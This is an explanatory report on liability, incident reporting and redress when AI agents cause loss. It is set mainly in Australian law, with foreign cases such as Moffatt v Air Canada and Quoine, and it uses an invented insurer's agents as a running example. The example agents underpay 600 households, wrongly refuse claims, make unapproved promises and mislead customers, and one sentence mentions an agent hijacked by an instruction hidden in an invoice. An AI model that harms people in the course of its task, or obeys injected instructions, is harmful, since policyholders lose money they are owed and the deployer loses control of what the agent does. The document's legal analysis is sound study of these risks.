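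Finally, the insurer reviews the grade for payments. The risk team had set it at 3 partly because staff checked large cuts, but the fault showed that many small cuts can avoid that check. The insurer could keep payments at grade 3 if the payment system now rejects any payment that doesn't match the invoice total. If the system can't prevent such underpayments, payments belong at grade 4, and a person would have to approve each one.

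### Whom an Australian insurer must notify

No Australian law requires a firm to report an incident simply because an AI agent caused it. Reporting duties depend on the kind of harm.

| Event | Whom to notify | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A data breach that is likely to cause someone serious harm | The OAIC and the people affected | As soon as practicable; a firm that only suspects a breach has up to 30 days to assess it |
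| A security incident that materially affects the insurer or its policyholders, or could have | APRA | 72 hours |
| An operational incident likely to have a material effect on the insurer's finances or critical operations | APRA | 72 hours |
| An outage of a critical operation beyond the insurer's own limit | APRA | 24 hours |
| A significant breach of financial services licence duties | ASIC | 30 days |

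The deadlines generally run from when the firm becomes aware of the event, which rewards slow detection. A firm that took 81 days to notice a fault could still meet every deadline in the table, although it might have to explain its monitoring.

The invoice fault is not a data breach, and A$120,000 is probably too little to have a material effect on an insurer's finances. The fault may well be a significant licence breach, because ASIC's test depends partly on how many similar breaches there were and whether they suggest poor compliance arrangements. But none of these duties sets a deadline for telling the 600 households.

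The voluntary Guidance for AI Adoption goes further, advising firms to report serious incidents, and how they might respond, to the relevant regulators or the public within a reasonable time. It also recommends reporting near misses and keeping in touch with the developer about incidents. In this example, other insurers that use the same model may be underpaying their customers too, and the supplier is best placed to warn those insurers.

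### Complaints and redress

Under the Guidance, people who challenge a decision should get a response, and whoever reads the complaints should be able to start putting things right. Some of this is already binding on insurers, which must answer most complaints within 30 days. A customer who is still unhappy can go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority for free, and the insurer is bound by the Authority's decision if the customer accepts it.

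Complaints can also reveal a fault that samples have missed, so the Guidance recommends watching them for systemic problems. If one in 50 of the underpaid households complained, the insurer would receive 12 complaints over three weeks. Twelve employees might each apologise, pay A$200 and close the file, and nobody would see the pattern. The insurer could avoid this by recording the agent and its model version on every complaint and counting the complaints each week.

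## Who is liable when an agent causes loss, and whether liability should rise with autonomy

In early 2026, the law firm Mallesons knew of no Australian case about liability for an AI agent's acts (*Agentic AI*), and the Governance Institute of Australia also says the question has not been fully tested. Someone who sues over a loss caused by an agent must therefore rely on laws that apply to any kind of loss. The most important difference between these laws is whether the person must prove that the firm was careless.

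### What a claimant has to prove in Australia

The simplest route for Agent C's claimants is to claim under the insurance policy, which doesn't require them to prove carelessness. The insurer must also act with the utmost good faith and can face civil penalties if it doesn't. People without a contract need another legal basis for their claim, and claimants whose losses go beyond the unpaid claim may need one too.

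A claim for misleading conduct is nearly as strict. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in trade generally, and the ASIC Act has a matching rule for financial services such as insurance. If Agent C wrongly tells a claimant that the policy covers a fence, and the claimant pays A$2,000 for a new one, the claimant can seek that money without proving that anyone was dishonest or careless.

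Consumers also have statutory guarantees. A repair company must provide its services with due care and skill, whether a person or an agent does the work. These guarantees don't apply to services under an insurance contract, so they are more useful against a retailer or tradesperson than against the invented insurer.

In negligence, the claimant has to show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss that wasn't too remote. Australian courts are reluctant to find a duty to protect people from purely financial loss, so a claim is easier for someone who has suffered injury or property damage. Mallesons warn that replacing a person with an agent without appropriate testing and safeguards could amount to negligence.

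Privacy law gives only partial protection. Since June 2025 people have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but only if it was intentional or reckless. If Agent C accidentally sends one family's photographs to another, the family could complain to the OAIC, which can order compensation, but would struggle to sue. An agent has no intentions that a court would recognise, so the claim would depend on what the insurer knew or intended.

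### Finding a state of mind in a system

Courts have traditionally looked for a senior person whose knowledge counts as the company's. That is difficult when software acted and no manager knew. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, offers an alternative called systems intentionality, which treats a company's systems, policies and practices as the evidence of what it knows and intends. A company presumably understands the essential features of a system it runs. If it claims a harmful result was a mistake, it has to prove it.

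The main authority is the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offering courses funded by federal loans had removed safeguards against enrolling people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they were signing up. The Court unanimously found that the college had acted unconscionably and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory, according to Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*.

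Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, used reasoning like Bant's. Justice Edelman included "the actions of automated processes" where senior people had authorised the system. Bant thinks two other judges arguably endorsed Justice Gordon's analysis, but accepts that the Court endorsed it only in part and only for the issues in the case. The reasoning about systems therefore lacks a clear majority, but the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026) records that a Victorian judge has approved it for proving misfeasance by a public body.

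If the insurer stopped Agent C as soon as it noticed the invoice fault that underpaid 600 households, it could probably show that the underpayments were a mistake. If it knew about the fault and let the agent carry on for three months, a court could treat underpayment as part of how the insurer chose to do business. Bant compares a firm that does this to a cook who claims to follow a cake recipe but keeps making pancakes.

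The model fits a fixed program better than it fits an agent. Bant writes that code "has no autonomy in decision-making", whereas Agent C chooses its own steps and may do something that nobody designed. But the insurer chooses the agent's limits, who reviews its work and what happens after a complaint. Those choices would be good evidence of the insurer's intentions, even if a single payment would not be.

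### Contracts that nobody approved

Under section 15C of the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made by an automated system isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The Governance Institute of Australia notes that the section doesn't settle whether the parties met the other requirements for a contract, such as intending to make one.

Internal limits on an agent may not protect a firm from liability for what the agent promises. Suppose Agent B could write its own emails and promised a customer A$500. The payment system would reject the transfer, but the customer could still argue that the promise was binding. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, applies the American law of apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe its chatbot could do. An Australian court might reach a similar result by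 considering how a reasonable customer would read the email. The insurer avoids most of this risk by letting Agent B send only approved templates.

The fullest judgment on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so few orders remained on its platform. The platform then wrongly flagged two traders as at risk of defaulting on their loans, and automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available. The only seller was the trading firm B2C2, whose software was set to charge about 10 bitcoin per Ethereum when the market was almost empty. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the traders paid roughly 250 times the usual price, a total of 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades.

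Quoine reversed the trades the next day and B2C2 sued. The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The trades were valid because both sides had chosen to deal through algorithms. To set them aside for mistake, Quoine had to show that B2C2's programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and had meant to exploit that. But the programmer had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

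This test depends on the programs being deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. If Agent C agreed an absurd price with a builder's agent, no programmer would have chosen that price in advance. A court might instead consider what the staff who set Agent C's limits and watched its work knew before the contract was made, but that would extend the Singapore decision.

A firm can also be the victim when someone deceives its software. The firm can sue, but it needs to show from the system's design that it relied on the false statement. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* describes how Denmark's tax authority lost a £1.4 billion fraud claim in England because the court found that its automated system had not been misled into paying refunds. If a plumber invented a call-out fee, the insurer would need evidence that Agent C checks such fees.

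### Can a firm disown its agent?

An employer is usually not liable for an employee who is "on a frolic of their own", as Mallesons put it. The Governance Institute of Australia thinks a firm could not avoid liability for an AI agent in this way. The agent is not a legal person, so Australian law is likely to treat it as part of the firm's IT systems. The institute adds that the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found no evidence of a problem in holding companies liable for what they do through AI.

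Lawyers most often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

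The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, rather than strictly liable, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the case is a poor guide to whether a firm with good test results would have been held liable.

Courts elsewhere have since rejected similar excuses. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, ruled against a cosmetic surgery business whose chatbot had wrongly described two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, as CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen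 e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes. That same month, a federal court in New York refused to let the US government blame ChatGPT for how it had sorted grants. The court called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to Sidley.

By contrast, City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that a court in Hangzhou, China, did not treat a chatbot's promise as a binding offer from its developer, because AI cannot form a legal intention. The court also found that the developer had done enough through its user agreement and its warnings about errors. A household dealing with its own insurer has a better reason to rely on what it reads than a user dealing with a chatbot's developer.

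The 2026 ruling that comes closest to dealing with a true agent concerns Comet, a browser whose assistant shops on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Comet's maker, Perplexity, that the assistant was not welcome, and won an injunction in March. An American appeal court cancelled it on 4 August. The anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and the court took this to mean a person, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, even though Perplexity's servers sent the assistant its instructions. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and concerns one statute, but it suggests that a firm that sends agents to other companies' websites may be treated as having accessed those sites itself.

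The IT view is therefore convincing on the question of whose act it was. But a firm doesn't automatically owe compensation when its computers fail. In negligence, the claimant must still prove carelessness. If a criminal hijacks Agent C through an instruction hidden in an invoice, the insurer's best defence is that its security was reasonable, rather than that the agent went rogue.

None of these foreign decisions binds an Australian court. A judge would start with Australian statutes and High Court decisions, including *Taylor v Johnson* (1983) on contracts made by mistake. *Quoine* deserves more attention than most foreign judgments because the majority included a former Chief Justice of Australia (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). *Moffatt* has much less weight because it is a small-claims decision and neither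 side appears to have had a lawyer.

### A sum for reasonable care

Australian negligence statutes require courts to consider how useful an activity is, as well as the likely harm and the burden of preventing it. Judges don't normally put numbers on these factors, but doing so makes the reasoning clearer.

After careful review, four of Agent C's refusals each week are still wrong. Suppose each costs the household A$3,000 on top of the unpaid claim, for example because rain gets in through a roof that nobody has repaired. (The household might recover some of this through the policy as well.) An extra check would cost the insurer A$120,000 a year and halve the number of wrongful refusals:

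2 a week × 52 weeks × A$3,000 = A$312,000

The check saves 104 households from a loss and prevents A$2.60 of harm for every dollar it costs. An insurer that owed these households a duty of care but left out the check would have trouble defending itself. If each mistake cost a household only A$50, the check would prevent A$5,200 of harm, and the insurer could reasonably leave it out.

Negligence law can therefore already require more care as decisions become more sensitive and agents more autonomous. If Agent C refused claims without human review, eight refusals a week would be wrong instead of four. The same check would then prevent A$624,000 of harm, so the case for it would be twice as strong.

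The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* also concludes that existing contract and tort law will govern most AI harms, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", so the Taskforce clearly considered autonomy and still saw no need for a new kind of liability. Stevens & Bolton note that the statement isn't binding, even in England.

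### The economic case for strict liability

After the insurer adds the check, 104 wrongful refusals a year remain, costing households another A$312,000. The insurer owes nothing for these under negligence if any further check would cost more than the losses it prevented, but under strict liability it pays for them no matter how careful it was.

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes how carefully a firm does something from how much of it the firm does. Courts can judge care fairly well, but they rarely have the information to say that a firm should have done less of an otherwise lawful activity. So a firm that has taken enough care to avoid liability can decide how much to do without considering the harm it still causes.

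In symbols, suppose a firm gains B(z) from z automated decisions, spends x on care for each and causes expected harm h(x) each time. The total benefit to everyone is

B(z) − z × (x + h(x))

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm its agent causes, so it counts that harm when deciding how much care to take and how many automated decisions to make. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs, so it ignores that harm when deciding how much to use the agent. As a result, it takes the right amount of care but makes too many automated decisions.

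Suppose Agent C's work on refusals saves the insurer A$400,000 a year. After paying for the check, the insurer is A$280,000 better off, but households lose A$312,000 from the agent's mistakes. If assessors working alone would make no such mistakes, using the agent leaves the insurer and households A$32,000 worse off in total. A careful insurer would still use it under negligence, because it would not have to pay for the households' losses. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it would probably keep Agent C for easier claims or stop using it for refusals.

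Shavell's argument is also limited because people at risk have less reason to protect themselves when a firm pays for everything, so negligence can work better where their behaviour matters more. That is not a strong objection here because a claimant can do little about Agent C's mistakes. Under either rule, customers who knew an insurer's error rate could also put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere, but few will ever know that rate.

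The larger problem is that strict liability works only if people claim compensation. If one in ten wrongly refused households did, the extra check would save the insurer A$31,200 a year in payouts but cost A$120,000. The check would pay for itself only if about 39% or more claimed. An insurer whose customers rarely claim would have little financial reason to add it, so strict liability can't replace regulators or a duty to tell people when an agent was involved.

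### Five ways to change the rules

The mildest proposal keeps negligence but raises the standard of care in steps. A court would expect the insurer to show that it randomly sampled Agent B's refunds and had people review Agent C's refusals. This would make the law more predictable, but households would still bear losses that occurred even though the insurer had met the standard.

Another proposal treats an agent like an employee. An employer normally pays for an employee's careless mistake at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised that person well. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so this rule doesn't apply to an agent, and the claimant has to prove that the firm itself was careless. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with an agent. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents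 as agents of whoever deploys them, as it would treat human writers or representatives. A court could hold the insurer liable if Agent C's decision fell below the standard of a competent assessor. This would close the gap in liability between employees and agents without making the insurer pay for mistakes that a competent assessor would also have made.

In 2020 the European Parliament went further and proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap on compensation. The proposal judged whether a system was high-risk by the severity and likelihood of possible harm, the system's autonomy and how people used it, much as the insurer's grades combine sensitivity and autonomy. The European Commission did not adopt the idea.

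Under a presumption of fault, if a firm couldn't produce the records it should have kept, the court would assume the firm had been careless unless the firm proved otherwise. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did something similar when it accepted the passenger's figure for the bereavement fare because Air Canada offered no evidence of its own. A formal presumption would give firms a stronger reason to keep good logs, but it wouldn't affect a firm that kept perfect records of a bad system.

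A safe harbour instead protects firms that meet their graded duties. Since 2018, Ohio has given firms that reasonably follow a recognised security standard a defence to some claims over data breaches. A safe harbour for agents would attract firms that want certainty, but it might also encourage them to treat completed paperwork as enough. The insurer could meet every duty for grade 3 and still underpay 600 households. A better version would protect compliant firms from penalties but leave them liable for compensation.

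| Rule | What the household must prove | Who bears the remaining A$312,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence with a rising standard | The insurer took less care than the grade called for | Households, if the insurer took enough care |
| Liability as if for an employee | A competent assessor would not have made the decision | The insurer, for mistakes of that kind |
| Strict liability | The refusal was wrong and caused the loss | The insurer |
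| Presumption of fault | The loss, and that required records are missing | The insurer, unless it proves that it took care |
| Full safe harbour | The insurer did not meet its graded duties | Households, if it met them |

### Would strict liability slow useful adoption?

Opponents say that strict liability would keep useful agents out of service. Keeping an agent out is the right result if it does more harm than good, but the objection is much stronger when the alternative is a person who makes more mistakes. Suppose assessors wrongly refuse five claims a week when they work alone and four when they work with Agent C. If the insurer had to pay for all four mistakes made with the agent, but only for careless mistakes made by assessors working alone, it might go back to having them work alone, even though they would make more mistakes.

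The same liability rule should apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. Insurance policies already work this way, since the insurer owes a valid claim whether a clerk or an agent refused it. Legislators could extend this approach to the further losses from a wrongful refusal without mentioning AI. Small firms would still find unpredictable bills harder to bear than large firms would, which is a good argument for capping liability or making insurance compulsory. There is little direct evidence of how these rules would affect firms' use of agents.

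### The human approver who takes the blame

If strict liability is tied to autonomy, a firm can also avoid it by adding a person to lower the agent's autonomy on paper. Suppose a strict rule covered only decisions made without human approval. If Agent C refused claims alone, the insurer would owe about A$1.25 million a year for the agent's eight mistakes a week. The insurer could escape the rule by having someone spend five minutes on each refusal, at a cost of A$20,800 a year. If that person caught two of the eight mistakes, households would still lose A$936,000 a year and would have to prove negligence to recover it.

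The approver could also be blamed, as Green warned. Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human, who may have had little control, takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with an unfamiliar emergency.

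An assessor at the insurer would probably not have to pay compensation personally, because employers normally pay for their staff's mistakes. But the assessor could lose a bonus or a job over a refusal that Agent C wrote and that the insurer gave the assessor five minutes to check.

A legislator could reduce this problem by letting human approval count only when the firm can prove that it works, for example by showing what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. A simpler rule would base strict liability on the sensitivity of the decision, however it was made. The insurer would then pay for wrongful refusals with or without an approver, and would employ one only if that person prevented enough mistakes to justify the salary. Autonomy would still matter to regulators and in negligence cases, where it affects which precautions are reasonable.

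### Sharing the loss with the developer

An injured person usually deals with the deployer, which may then try to recover money from its supplier. Ashurst lists the usual contract terms: warranties about the product, indemnities for certain losses and caps on liability. If a model change caused the A$120,000 invoice fault and the supplier's contract capped its liability at A$40,000, the insurer would bear at least A$80,000, plus the cost of finding and writing to 600 households.

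Contracts don't always decide who pays. In many Australian claims over careless or misleading conduct that causes financial loss or property damage, the court divides responsibility among the wrongdoers, and each pays only its own share. If the supplier were 30% responsible for a household's loss, the household might have to claim that 30% from the supplier separately. Although this is fair to the insurer, it is hard on a household that has never heard of the supplier.

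The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes developers more directly liable. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

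The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If an agent that manages a home's heating switched it off in January and a pipe burst, the owner could claim for the damage. The directive would not cover Agent C's underpayments. Deployers are not normally liable under it, but a firm that builds its own agent, or substantially modifies someone else's, can count as the manufacturer.

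A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers. If a firm ignored a court's order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed that the firm had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that a proven fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after member states and the Parliament failed to agree. An EU claimant who suffers a purely financial loss therefore still depends mainly on national law, which varies by country.

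### Insurance and its exclusions

A firm can pass some of its liability on to insurers, but its existing policies may not cover its agents. Many older policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover it is open to dispute. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had already drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes, that applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

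Insurers are wary partly because many claims could arrive at once. A faulty update to a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. An insurer that covered 500 firms using the same model, each with a A$120,000 invoice fault, would face A$60 million in claims from one mistake.

In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer insurance developed by the start-up Armilla, which covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy requires a measure of how well the tool worked at the start, so a firm with good test results should find it easier to buy the policy and claim on it.

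Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if every firm pays the same premium. If adding the A$120,000 check cut the invented insurer's own premium by A$150,000 a year, the insurer would have a reason to add it even if few households ever sued. To set premiums this way, the underwriter would need the agent's grades, error rates and incident history, and enough past claims to know what those records predict.
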